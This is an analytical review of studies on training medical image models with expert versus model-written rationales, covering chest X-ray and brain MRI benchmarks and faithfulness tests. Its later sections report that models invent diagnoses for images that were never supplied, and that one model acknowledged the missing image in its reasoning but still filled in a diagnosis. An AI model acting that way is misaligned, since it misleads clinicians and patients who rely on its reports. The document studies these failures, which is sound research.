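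| Training data | Accuracy (95% interval) | F1 (95% interval) | Normal images correct | Abnormal images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales and cursor traces | 62.7% (59–66) | 59.3 (55–64) | 71.0% | 54.3% |
| Human rationales | 52.3% (48–56) | 50.7 (46–55) | 55.7% | 49.0% |
| Reports | 50.5% (46–55) | 51.1 (47–55) | 49.3% | 51.7% |
| None (the original model) | 40.3% (36–44) | 6.8 (4–10) | 76.3% | 4.3% |
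| GPT 5.2 rationales | 25.0% (22–28) | 18.5 (14–23) | 33.0% | 17.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 58.5% (55–62) | 58.7 (54–63) | 58.0% | 59.0% |

The intervals account for random variation in which images were in the test, but not for variation between training runs, because each version was trained only once.

For anyone planning a dataset, the most important comparison is between human rationales and reports. Supervision with human rationales alone gave 1.8 points higher accuracy than reports, well within the margin of error, and a slightly lower F1. Human rationales did better on the NIH images (64.3% against 57.7%) and worse on the MIMIC ones (40.3% against 43.3%). Sharma and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves classification relative to reports, but these figures hardly support that. Hospitals already have reports, while human rationales take up experts' time. On this evidence, spoken rationales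 without traces make little difference to accuracy, so the reason to collect them would be to get a model that explains itself.

Adding the cursor traces raised accuracy by 10.4 points, or 62 more correct answers on the 600 images. About 50 of those 62 were on normal X-rays from MIMIC, where the share of correct answers rose from 35.3% to 68.7%. On the NIH images, the total gain was only 2 points. So the traces mainly stopped the model from reporting disease on normal X-rays from one of the two collections, which is useful but narrower than a general improvement in diagnosis. The best version did not differ significantly from MedGemma 1.5 (p = 0.108).

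Three radiologists rated the reasoning of four of the models from 1 to 5. The report-trained model was left out because it doesn't write any. Each cell gives the mean for NIH and then for MIMIC:

| Training data | Support for conclusions | Location | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales and cursor traces | 4.08 / 4.68 | 4.33 / 4.26 | 4.50 / 4.63 |
| Human rationales | 4.36 / 4.73 | 4.00 / 3.84 | 4.69 / 4.36 |
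| GPT 5.2 rationales | 3.78 / 3.38 | 3.43 / 3.14 | 3.05 / 3.65 |
| None (the original model) | 3.83 / 4.29 | 3.89 / 4.17 | 3.53 / 3.00 |

Both models trained on human rationales scored higher than the model trained on GPT 5.2 rationales on every measure, often by a full point. On the factual accuracy scale, a 3 means one or two invented findings and a 5 means none. Sharma and colleagues state that both human-rationale models also beat the original model on every measure, but in the table, the model trained on human rationales alone scored lower than the original for location on MIMIC (3.84 versus 4.17).

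These ratings do not measure completeness. A model that overlooks a collapsed lung and describes a normal chest is not marked down for factual accuracy, because it has invented no findings. This helps explain how the original model, which recognised 4.3% of the abnormal images, received respectable ratings.

### Why the GPT 5.2 version scored below the original model

The model trained on GPT 5.2's rationales got three quarters of the images wrong, a lower accuracy than with no training at all. This is surprising because radiologists had rated GPT 5.2's own rationales 4.14 out of 5, so one would expect a model trained on its rationales to be mediocre, not this inaccurate.

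The choice of measure partly explains the result. Half the test images are normal, so a model that always answered "normal" would score 50%. The original model tended to answer "normal" and recognised only about 13 of the 300 abnormal images. The version trained on GPT 5.2's rationales recognised 51, but it got only 99 of the normal images right, compared with 229 for the original model. The trained version therefore had a higher F1, at 18.5 against 6.8. Both models perform poorly, and which is worse depends on whether missed disease or false alarms matter more to the user.

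The way the findings were extracted could also matter. Sharma and colleagues used regular expressions, which search a text for set patterns of words. A pattern written for "cardiomegaly" can miss "the cardiac silhouette is enlarged", and one that handles negation badly can count "no effusion" as an effusion. Several results look odd enough to suggest a problem of this kind:

- The original model is described as calling nearly all MIMIC images normal. But it got only 58% of the normal ones right, and a model that called everything normal would get all of them right.
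- The version trained on GPT 5.2's rationales found an enlarged heart in 4% of the NIH cases and 33% of the MIMIC cases. The version trained on human rationales found it in 92% and 50%.
- The report-trained version found fluid in the lungs in 58% of the NIH cases and in none of the MIMIC ones.

Each of these disease groups has only about 25 images, so some of the swings will be due to chance. The radiologists, whose ratings did not depend on the extraction, also rated the GPT 5.2 version below the original model on five of the six scores, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. Having a person read a hundred of the outputs would show how much of it those errors explain.

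Unequal information better explains the gap between human and synthetic rationales. The human readers had the original reports, while GPT 5.2 seems to have had only the images. The human rationales may therefore contain much of what was in the reports, which would fit the nearly equal accuracy of the versions trained on human rationales and on reports. Giving GPT 5.2 the reports as well would make the comparison fairer and almost certainly improve its rationales.

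The missing report also affects the final diagnosis, because when GPT 5.2 misread an X-ray, its rationale ended in the wrong findings and the model trained on it learned them. The experiment therefore compares mostly correct diagnoses explained by people with less reliable diagnoses explained by a model. In S-Chain, by contrast, GPT-4.1 had the correct label, and its steps appear to have helped. The simplest explanation for both results is that synthetic reasoning helps somewhat when it leads to a correct answer and does harm when it often leads to a wrong one. Discarding the GPT 5.2 rationales whose findings contradicted the report would have been an easy way to test this.

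The amount of training may also have differed. If the models trained on all of CheXthought's human rationales, they had about twice as many texts as a model trained on one synthetic rationale or report per image, so three passes through the data would have taken about twice as many training steps.

Together, the ratings make it likely that the human rationales were better training data than GPT 5.2's unfiltered ones. The 27-point accuracy gap is a poor estimate of how much better, and it is weak evidence about synthetic rationales written with access to the report.

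### Gains without an expert-written comparison

Several other studies show that models improve after training on reasoning steps that a language model wrote or organised. None includes a model trained on expert-written rationales, so they can't show which source is better. They are evidence against the idea that synthetic supervision is generally harmful.

Fan and colleagues trained six existing image models with and without Step-CoT's reasoning steps, which DeepSeek-R1 extracted from clinicians' reports. The steps raised diagnostic accuracy by between 3.8 points (BiomedCLIP, from 69.3%) and 9.3 points (VisualBERT, from 56.2%). Accuracy also rose by 5.2 to 7.3 points on ChestX-ray8, an external dataset, so the gains don't just reflect patterns specific to DeepSeek-R1's labelling.

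The models remained poor at finding disease, though. Sensitivity rose by only about 2 points in each model, to 21.7% at best. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases (guessing scores 50), rose more, from 55.6 to 76.0 for BiomedCLIP. The steps seem to have helped the models tell diseases apart without making them report disease much more often. Since the steps contain details from the reports that a bare diagnosis leaves out, such as the location and pattern of an opacity, the gain may come mostly from the extra information rather than from reasoning in sequence.

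Baghbanzadeh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OpenMedReason and tested it on four sets of questions similar to its training data and two that were less similar:

| Training | Four similar sets | Two less similar sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 29.0% |
| Rationales written without source articles | 66.4% | 29.8% |
| Article-based rationales added | 67.4% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 69.2% | 32.5% |

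The first step produced a large gain on the similar sets, but nearly three quarters of it came from SLAKE alone, where accuracy rose from 62.3% to 79.6%. Practice with that kind of question could explain much of this. The gain on less similar questions came mostly from the article-based rationales, which were based on a human account of the image. That fits the pattern in the other studies, but the article-based records also added new questions and new kinds of images. The contribution of the reasoning remains unknown because no version was trained on the same questions and answers without rationales.

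The quality of the model's reasoning rose even more sharply, from 37.4 to 77.8 on checklists of observations, medical facts and inferences. GPT-5 mini wrote the checklists from rationales it had edited, and it also did the scoring. Its own reasoning scored 70.9. Since the small model outscored its teacher, GPT-5 mini, on checklists that GPT-5 mini wrote, it has probably learned, among other things, to cover the points GPT-5 mini tends to include.

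*Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful evidence in favour of synthetic rationales. Its models compare several images and draw a box, for example around whatever has changed between two scans, but they don't make diagnoses. One model drafted each rationale and a larger one rewrote it, and both were given the correct box. A medical expert accepted 98% of a sample of 2,000 rationales.

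On 9,630 questions, a small model trained on these rationales had a mean IoU of 74.96%, compared with 71.39% for the same model trained only on the boxes. The difference was 3.56 points (95% interval 3.13 to 4.00) in a paired comparison, which S-Chain lacks. The rationales improved results on five of the eight tasks but lowered them by 2.2 to 3.2 points on the other three. Nearly all of the gain came from two tasks about spotting differences, which improved by about 15 points each. The average change across the other six was about half a point.

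There is reason to doubt those two large gains. MedSeq-Grounder, an older model trained only on boxes, scored over 83% on the same two tasks. In this comparison, the box-only model scored about 67% and the model with rationales scored 81–83%. Boxes alone can therefore be enough for a high score, and the box-only model here may have trained badly. Dukre and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each model only once, and that the box-only model differed in its batch size, its optimiser and how they chose its final version.

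Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that training language models on rationales sometimes lowers their performance, and that the effect depends on task difficulty. S-Chain tests only one task, so it can't show whether its result would hold for another.

### Looking for the opposite result

If expert rationales are better only because of how these two studies were set up, other studies would probably have found synthetic rationales to be better, but no training study on medical images seems to have done so. The closest result comes from prompting, where the rationales are part of the instructions and the model doesn't change. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on a text classification task, model-written rationales improved one version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 by 34%, compared with 15% for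 prompts that people had optimised. Human rationales were also less reliable, raising one model's score by 18% and lowering another's by 24%. The suggested reason is that the model-written rationales followed a consistent scheme, which is plausible for text, but a consistent scheme doesn't help a model that can't see whether the fissure on a scan is wide.

The absence of an opposite result is weak evidence because so few groups have run the comparison. No one outside the original team appears to have repeated the S-Chain experiment, either with new patients or with a newer model writing the synthetic steps. The most informative missing version would use rationales that a current model writes with the report in view, filtered for agreement with it. Another group could add these to CheXthought fairly easily, since its existing rationales are public and its images already have reports.

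## Which steps carry the gain

S-Chain's main experiment replaced the doctors' boxes, descriptions and grades with GPT-4.1's all at once, so it can't show which of them accounted for the gain. Anyone planning a dataset needs to know this to decide how to divide experts' limited time between tasks such as drawing boxes and writing descriptions. Le-Duc and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that separate the effects of the steps, and two other studies gave models help with location or description while the models answered.

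### Correct steps supplied during the test

Le-Duc and colleagues took ExGra-Med, already trained on the doctors' steps, and replaced some of the steps it wrote during the test with the doctors' own. Without help, the model diagnosed 60.4% of the slices correctly. The doctors' boxes raised this by about 2 points, and the boxes and descriptions together raised it to 99%, or about 15 errors in 1,542 slices. A further version added the doctors' grades, but accuracy was already too high for the experiment to show how much the grades help.

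One reading is that the model is limited mainly by its inability to reliably describe what an image shows. On this reading, it can get from findings to a diagnosis, and information about where to look helps it only a little. Le-Duc and colleagues take roughly this view and conclude that accurate reasoning makes the final prediction "almost trivial".

The other reading is that the doctors' descriptions nearly spell out the label, and S-Chain's public records support this. The description "mild atrophy opening of sulci, mild shrinkage of cerebral cortex" appears word for word for at least three patients, all labeled mild dementia. Descriptions of slices without dementia list absent findings, such as "No cortical atrophy", while one for moderate dementia mentions "substantial" widening. A few descriptions even include the score from the rating scale. A model could get most of the way to 99%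 by matching "mild" with "mild dementia", which takes no medical knowledge. Training a classifier on the descriptions without the images would test this, since reaching 99% would show that the text alone is enough to predict the label.

Both readings can be true, because the model may in effect make its diagnosis while it writes the description. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often it gets this right. Let d be the share of slices where the model's own description points to the correct label, and r the chance of a correct diagnosis after a description that doesn't:

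accuracy = 0.99 × d + r × (1 − d)

If the model never guesses right after a bad description (r = 0), an accuracy of 60.4% means that 61% of its descriptions are good (d = 61%). If it still guesses right a third of the time after a bad description, d is only 41%. So about half of the descriptions probably point to the wrong diagnosis, even though the model trained on more than 10,000 slices that doctors had described.

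That also limits what we can conclude about annotation from the 99%. It shows how much perfect descriptions would help during a test, when a doctor has in effect already read the scan. The experiment doesn't address whether adding another thousand expert descriptions to the training set would make the model's own descriptions much better.

### Boxes from the wrong images

Le-Duc and colleagues also changed the boxes in the training data. In one version, they gave each slice the boxes from another slice but kept its own description, grade and label. In another, they removed the boxes.

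| What ExGra-Med trained on | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' boxes, descriptions, grades and labels | 60.4% | 59.6 |
| The same, with boxes from other slices | 55.4% | 54.3 |
| The same, without boxes | 44.4% | 41.8 |
| Labels only | 49.4% | 46.9 |

The version with wrong boxes beat the one without boxes by 11 points, and correct boxes added only another 5. More than two thirds of the apparent benefit of boxes therefore doesn't depend on their being correct, although the paper concludes that accurate boxes play "a critical role".

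Surprisingly, wrong boxes still helped, possibly because they weren't very wrong. The doctors drew boxes around the same few brain regions in every patient, so a box from another slice will sometimes land on the right structure. The model could learn the usual positions from these boxes, and writing them out might direct its output toward the areas that matter. The model trained on the correct boxes may not locate regions much better than the usual positions would, since its boxes had a mean IoU of only 25% with the doctors'. Le-Duc and colleagues don't report the IoU of the model trained on swapped boxes, which would have been the most useful comparison.

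Alternatively, the model may benefit from writing any text before the description. A dozen coordinates give it a dozen more rounds of computation before it generates the first word about the hippocampus. Replacing the coordinates with a meaningless string of the same length would test this.

Chance is also a plausible explanation, since the 11-point difference corresponds to about 170 slices, or one average test patient. The result without boxes looks especially doubtful because it is 5 points below training on labels alone. That would mean the doctors' descriptions and grades made the model worse, even though GPT-4.1's flawed steps made the models better.

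Based on the reported gap of 4 to 5 points, ExGra-Med reached an accuracy of around 56% with GPT-4.1's steps. It reached 55.4% with the doctors' descriptions and grades but swapped boxes. If both figures are right, the doctors' text was no better for diagnosis than GPT-4.1's when paired with the wrong boxes, and the experts' advantage came from the boxes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that description matters most, although differences this small could easily disappear in a second run.

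Training with boxes produced a gain of 16 points, but most of that gain also appears when the boxes come from another person's scan. Comparing training with and without boxes is therefore not enough to show that the model learned to base its diagnosis on the marked regions. Any study that credits a gain to region labels or descriptions should include a control with swapped ones. S-Chain did not test descriptions from other slices, so nobody knows how much of their benefit depends on their being true.

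In CheXthought, adding radiologists' cursor traces to the training data raised accuracy but didn't align the model's focus with the radiologists'. Sharma and colleagues compared the traces with maps from Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of an image most affected the output. The average correlation across ten findings was practically zero both without traces in the training data (0.083) and with them (−0.004). Grad-CAM is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but the result fits the pattern in S-Chain, where location data helped without clear evidence that the model used the location.

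### Drawing the region on the image

How a model receives a region seems to matter a good deal. ExGra-Med reached 62% accuracy when Le-Duc and colleagues gave it the doctors' boxes as coordinates in the text, and 73% when they drew the boxes as outlines on the image.

A likely reason is that the model has to convert coordinates into positions among the image patches. If each patch is 14 pixels wide, the corner of a box at (100, 120) lies in the eighth column and ninth row, and the model has to learn from examples that these digits refer to that patch. A drawn outline needs no conversion because it changes the patches themselves. Le-Duc and colleagues report that with coordinates, the model often named the right anatomy but gave little attention to the numbers.

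Correct boxes may therefore have added only 2 points in the earlier test partly because the model reads coordinates poorly, and knowing the location could add closer to 13. Extra training losses that tied the description to the region added about 2 points.

The 73% depends on a doctor having already marked the regions, so it doesn't show what the model could achieve alone. If software drew the model's own boxes instead, most would be in the wrong place. The number and size of the doctors' boxes could also vary with the severity of the disease, so the boxes may reveal more than location. Drawing another patient's boxes on the slice would show whether position matters. Even with the right regions outlined, the model got more than a quarter of the slices wrong, so it often can't interpret what is inside those regions.

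### When reasoning in words lowers accuracy

The low score without boxes may not be due to chance, because other models also do worse when they have to write out what they see. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (March 2026) tested seven models on five sets of medical image questions, asking each model either to answer in a word or phrase or to reason step by step first. Reasoning first lowered every model's average accuracy, by 1.4 points (Grok-4-fast) to 14.3 points (Hulu-Med, a medical model). Accuracy fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and question set, and rose by less than a tenth of a point in the other. On non-medical questions, step-by-step reasoning helped the one model for which the study gives a comparison.

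The proposed explanation is a "perception bottleneck". The model first turns the image into words, and as the text gets longer, it relies more on those words and less on the image, so an early mistake carries through. A direct answer avoids this because the model never has to commit to a description. Jung and colleagues give an example in which the question was whether an abdominal scan was T1-weighted, an MRI setting that shows fluid as dark, or T2-weighted, which shows it as bright. One model wrote that most abdominal scans are T2-weighted and assumed this one was too, without checking. A model trained with their method also leaned towards T2 at first, but then identified bright fat and dark fluid in the scan and correctly changed its answer to T1. A box around one region wouldn't have helped much here, since the evidence was spread across the image.

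Some results in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* fit this explanation but also have other possible explanations. When the researchers blurred the images, accuracy fell faster with step-by-step reasoning than with direct answers. It also fell further with reasoning when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. They see this as a sign that reasoning depends more on the image, while direct answers rely on guesses from the question's wording. But reasoning may also lead a model to decline to answer when there is nothing to see, which is good behaviour even though it counts as an error. The large drops for medical models could partly come from their training, which may have favoured short answers.

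The more direct test was to supply the missing perception. SLAKE, one of the five question sets, comes with boxes around the relevant regions. The researchers added these to the prompt as text, along with a description of the image:

| Model | Direct, no help | Direct, with both | Step by step, no help | Step by step, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 84.4% | 66.2% | 84.5% |
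| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 85.1% | 68.7% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 85.6% | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 88.5% | 63.2% | 77.9% |

Qwen3-VL-8B gained 18.3 points when it reasoned step by step. For the first three models, a good description removed the disadvantage of reasoning but gave it no meaningful advantage, since scores with and without reasoning ended within 0.2 points of each other. Once a model has a good description, reasoning seems to make little difference on these questions.

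It is less clear whether boxes or descriptions helped more. In step-by-step reasoning, InternVL3 gained 11.3 points from descriptions alone and 7.0 from boxes alone. Lingshu gained 2.7 points from descriptions and 7.0 from boxes, and Hulu-Med gained about 9 points from either.

A model wrote the descriptions that the study calls "expert-level", so the gains do not show how a doctor's description compares with a model's. They do show that a model-written description can be good enough to help a weaker model. As with S-Chain, the text may also have contained some of the answers. If the question is which organ looks abnormal and the description names it, the weaker model can simply copy the answer.

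Incorrect boxes and descriptions lowered step-by-step accuracy in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, whereas swapped boxes in S-Chain were better than none. These results are compatible because ExGra-Med trained on the swapped boxes and could learn to ignore them. The models in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* received the incorrect information in the prompt, without such training.

### When the final step is hard

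The description step may seem so decisive because S-Chain's last step is easy. A doctor diagnosing a real patient, by contrast, has to combine many slices, earlier scans and the patient's history.

*BrainTRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning about brain MRI over time, breaks each case into steps and scores them separately. GPT-5-mini passed the most steps overall (24.5%), and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the final synthesis (7.1%). Neither got every step right in any of the 70 cases. According to the paper, the bottleneck is carrying evidence forward and combining it at the end, not any single act of recognition.

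The zero out of 70 is weak evidence that the last step is unusually hard. If a case had four steps and a model had an independent 24.5% chance of passing each, it would complete 0.4% of cases and probably none of the 70. Failures of recognition alone could therefore explain the result. The 7.1% is better evidence, though a model that has misread the earlier scans is unlikely to combine them correctly. Newer models have since replaced both of these models.

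When Fan and colleagues removed parts of the network in Step-CoT, the steps with obvious visual cues stayed fairly accurate, but the steps for an abnormality's pattern and for the diagnosis became markedly less accurate. The clinician in that study also found the descriptive steps hard, matching the dataset's labels 66% of the time on an abnormality's distribution and 69% on its pattern, compared with 72% on its presence and 73% on the diagnosis. Some of the mismatches may be DeepSeek-R1's labelling errors. Either way, the descriptive labels seem to need review most.

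### Search paths as hints

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a radiologist's way of searching an X-ray could help a model that had not been trained on it. They wrote search paths as text and added them to the prompt for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and MedGemma 1.5. Narrow paths stayed near the centre of the chest, central paths moved up and down the middle, and broad paths reached the edges of the lungs. As a control, they used points scattered at random.

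The table shows how often the model got a case right with a hint after failing it without one. "Missed disease" means the model had named none of the correct findings, and "false alarm" means it had reported disease on a normal X-ray.

| Failure | Model | Narrow | Central | Broad | Random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed disease | Qwen3-VL | 70% | 68% | 67% | 12% |
| Missed disease | MedGemma 1.5 | 76% | 78% | 54% | 41% |
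| False alarm | Qwen3-VL | 83% | 56% | 44% | 21% |
| False alarm | MedGemma 1.5 | 93% | 75% | 58% | 14% |

These are large effects for a few lines of text, and two results suggest that they don't come from the hints revealing where the finding is. Broad paths covered about 12 of the 16 zones of the chest on average, so they gave little information about location, yet they worked almost as well as narrow ones when Qwen3-VL had missed a disease. The hints also helped on normal X-rays, which have no finding to locate.

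But the hints might still have contained information about the answer. A general instruction to search carefully might make a model report more, which would recover missed disease but cause more false alarms. An instruction that made it cautious would do the opposite. Narrow paths greatly reduced both missed disease and false alarms, so either they improved how the models read the images or they differed between normal and abnormal X-rays in a way that hinted at the answer.

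Sharma and colleagues don't make clear where each path came from. They tested every image with all three types of path, but most images in CheXthought have only two readers, so many of the paths can't have come from someone who read that image. They may have been typical examples of each type. Sharma and colleagues also present representative paths for each of the 14 labels, and if they chose hints according to an image's known label, the hints could have pointed to the usual site of the disease. A better control than random points would be a real path from the image of a patient with a different diagnosis, much like the swapped boxes in S-Chain.

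The table also leaves out the harm to cases the model already had right. On normal X-rays that Qwen3-VL had read correctly, narrow paths added 0.3 invented findings per image, and central and broad paths added about 1. Across all 150 normal X-rays, the net effect would be about 75 fewer invented findings with narrow paths and 20 to 30 more with central or broad ones. This total is the relevant figure in a clinic, where nobody knows in advance which X-rays the model will misread.

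### Which step to annotate first

An expert's work on a step is most valuable when the step strongly affects the diagnosis and a model would do it badly alone. Descriptions seem to affect the diagnosis most, and correct ones almost settled it in S-Chain. Models do worst at drawing bounding boxes, and GPT-4.1's were nearly useless, but replacing the doctors' boxes with wrong ones lowered performance by only 5 points. It seems best to have experts describe what is visible first, although the evidence is not strong.

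To avoid descriptions that just repeat the label, doctors could write them before they see the diagnosis and record each feature separately, such as the width of the choroid fissure and the volume of the hippocampus. Software could then work out a Scheltens grade from those features, so grading is probably the easiest step to leave until last. Experts would still need to grade a sample, because two features can indicate different grades.

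A rough mark of the region is worth adding if it takes little time, and developers should try drawing it on the image before relying on coordinates. Location is likely to matter more for other diseases than in S-Chain. A model can learn the usual position of the hippocampus without a box, but a small nodule can be anywhere in the lungs. For a task like that, it may be better to have experts mark the location first.

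## Testing whether the stated reasoning reflects the image

The radiologists' ratings in the CheXthought study can't show whether a rationale is faithful. A model that ignored every X-ray and always described a normal chest would still write true rationales for all the normal images.

The most direct tests of faithfulness change the image or the reasoning and check whether the output changes too. Others change neither and instead examine the model's internal calculations or the logic of its text.

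| Test | What researchers do | What a faithful model does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | Ask about an image without supplying one | Points out that the image is missing | Describes findings anyway |
| Covered region | Black out the area that shows the finding | Stops reporting the finding | Still reports it |
| Saliency map | Estimate which parts of the image affected the output | Relies on the regions its rationale cites | Relies on other regions, or barely on the image |
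| Altered rationale | Change one detail in the model's reasoning | Changes its answer to match | Keeps its old answer |
| Logical consistency | Check whether the diagnosis follows from the stated findings | Gives a diagnosis that follows | Gives one that doesn't |

### Taking the image away

Sharma and colleagues asked four models to interpret a chest X-ray step by step but gave them no X-ray. All four reported findings every time, including both models trained on human rationales. This isn't surprising, because every training example came with an image, so none showed a refusal to interpret a missing image.

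The 100% figure is less informative than it looks, partly because the prompt never changed, so repeated trials could differ only through randomness in the model's output. The results table also labels the figure a "response rate", which might include descriptions of a normal chest. That would fit the original, untrained model, which called most X-rays normal when given an image. Describing a normal chest without an image is still a failure, but a less alarming one than inventing a disease.

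Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of this test in *Mirage*. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them to models without images or any hint that something was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. They called responses that did neither mirages. Every model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

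Newer models vary much more. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three of them that an image was attached when it wasn't and gave a patient's age, sex and race. Vohra tested 36 combinations of patient and image type, 100 times each. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 and Claude Opus 4.7 for six, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined. The invented diagnoses varied with the patient's description. For a 32-year-old Black man's nonexistent chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 77% of the time.

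In one of Vohra's tests, Claude was given no image and asked about a "skin mole" on a 65-year-old white man. It diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. In 62 of those, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that there was no image but still filled in the separate diagnosis field, which it could have left empty. Somebody reading only the reasoning would think that it had declined. When the prompt said "skin lesion" instead, Claude declined every time.

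A missing image may be easier to detect than an unusable one, so *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also tests blank images, the wrong image of the right type, and images from another field. It also changes the training objective to discourage mirages. Expert rationales for real images are unlikely to prevent mirages on their own, because they don't teach a model when not to write a rationale.

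### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images.

This ratio exaggerates the problem because it ignores lucky guesses. The test uses only yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, one of the benchmarks, so a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them would keep 50/70, or 71%, of its accuracy. On MedXpertQA-MM, where each question has five options, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 65.5% with them. If the 20% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores, the model kept about half of its above-chance accuracy, which is still a large share.

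Some of that is legitimate, since a question may describe the patient's symptoms and a doctor would use them too. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, therefore used 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them, when guessing would give 20%. Its score without images fell to 20% when the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, so the original options apparently contained clues. GPT-4o had the worst score without images, 3%, because it usually refused to answer, which was the right thing to do.

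The most extreme result in *Mirage* comes from a small text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, which has 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen 2.5 is older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers before this training.

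This result shows that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't prove a model used the X-ray. It doesn't mean that the model could replace a radiologist. The model had trained on the benchmark's own questions and could learn how their wording gives away the answer, while the radiologists presumably had no such training. Asadi and colleagues also found the model's explanations comparable to the reference ones, and sometimes indistinguishable from them. They describe no blinded rating, so this is partly an impression, but it is a good reason not to treat a convincing rationale as evidence that a model used the image.

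Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This filter left only about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On one of them, MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The remaining questions are evidently the ones that models find hardest, so the new score can't measure visual ability either. Asadi and colleagues recommend using such scores only to compare models.

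Models may still use images some of the time. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which they see as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But GPT-5 still followed the new image about half the time, although the text hadn't changed.

A model could also ignore an image it has been given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same questions with and without the image. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and not mirage-like if it declined to answer without the image. On matched pairs of responses, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity distinguished the two kinds 57–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels are rough because a model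 that reads the image properly will still give the same answer twice if its guess without the image was right. The result justifies further investigation but does not provide a working detector.

### Covering the finding

For their second test, Sharma and colleagues blacked out the area relevant to each abnormality in 300 chest X-rays that they had kept out of training. The table shows how often the models still reported the hidden finding and, for comparison, their accuracy on the abnormal X-rays in the separate diagnostic test, where nothing was covered.

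| Model | Finding reported with its region covered | Accuracy on uncovered abnormal X-rays (different images) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human rationales and cursor traces | 4% | 54.3% |
| Trained on human rationales | 6% | 49.0% |
| Original model | 19.6% | 4.3% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 47.4% | 59.0% |

The test leaves out the model trained on GPT 5.2's synthetic rationales and the model trained on reports, so it can't show whether expert rationales ground a model in the image better than synthetic ones do, the comparison that matters most here. Sharma and colleagues had already trained both models, so including them would have taken little extra work.

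The results for the models trained on human rationales are encouraging but incomplete. A model that never noticed a finding would also pass the test, because it wouldn't report the finding once it was covered. Sharma and colleagues don't say how often each model reported the finding before they covered it. The right-hand column suggests that the models trained on human rationales would often have reported it, so 4% and 6% probably reflect a real drop. Covering the region may have made little difference to MedGemma. The original model seems to have reported findings more often when they were hidden than when they were visible, which probably means that it mentions some findings whatever the image shows. It still reported fluid around the lung in 75% of the cases where that region was covered.

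The black box could also affect the models directly. Air looks black on an X-ray, so a black rectangle might resemble a collapsed lung, and both the original model (42%) and MedGemma (75%) often reported a collapsed lung when the region was covered. The models trained on human rationales might have treated the box as a sign of a poor image and reported fewer findings of every kind. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere in the image would test for these effects, because a faithful model should still report the finding. The number of images also seems small. Every rate for an individual finding in the models trained on human rationales is a multiple of 10%, and most of MedGemma's are multiples of one seventh.

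Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, include the missing baseline. They used only cases that a model first answered correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps until the image was black. At each step the model could choose "I don't know". Once confident correct answers were no more common than a constant guess would achieve, MedGemma still gave a diagnosis or a yes/no answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage. Some of those answers may have been justified, since a blurred image can still contain evidence. The other two models had too few confident correct answers to test, so the result applies only to MedGemma.

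Sharma and colleagues also tested whether models recognised poor image quality. The original model and both models trained on human rationales recognised every blurred X-ray as poor, compared with 20% for MedGemma. For low-resolution X-rays, the original model recognised 62%, the model trained on human rationales alone 30%, and the model trained on both rationales and cursor traces 90%. Training on human rationales alone seems to have made the model worse at recognising low resolution, even though the annotators had commented on image quality.

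Another test reversed the order of a patient's X-rays. A model that compares the images should then describe an improving patient as getting worse. The model trained on human rationales and traces described the change correctly in 87% of reversed series, and MedGemma did so in 24%. On series in the right order, they scored 95% and 59%. This is good evidence that the first model compares the images rather than assuming a typical course of disease. But the two models differ in much more than their rationales, so the gap can't be attributed to expert supervision.

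### What saliency maps can show

Sharma and colleagues made their saliency maps with Grad-CAM, which starts from the model's feature maps, A₁, A₂ and so on. Each is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. For an output with score y, such as the word "effusion", the method computes:

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

The weight αₖ is the average rate at which y changes when the values in Aₖ change. An area is bright if it contains patterns that raise the score.

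The maps hardly matched the radiologists' cursor traces. The average correlation was 0.083 when the model was trained without traces and −0.004 when it was trained with them. Training with traces improved the match for some findings, such as consolidation, and worsened it for others, including pneumothorax and pneumonia.

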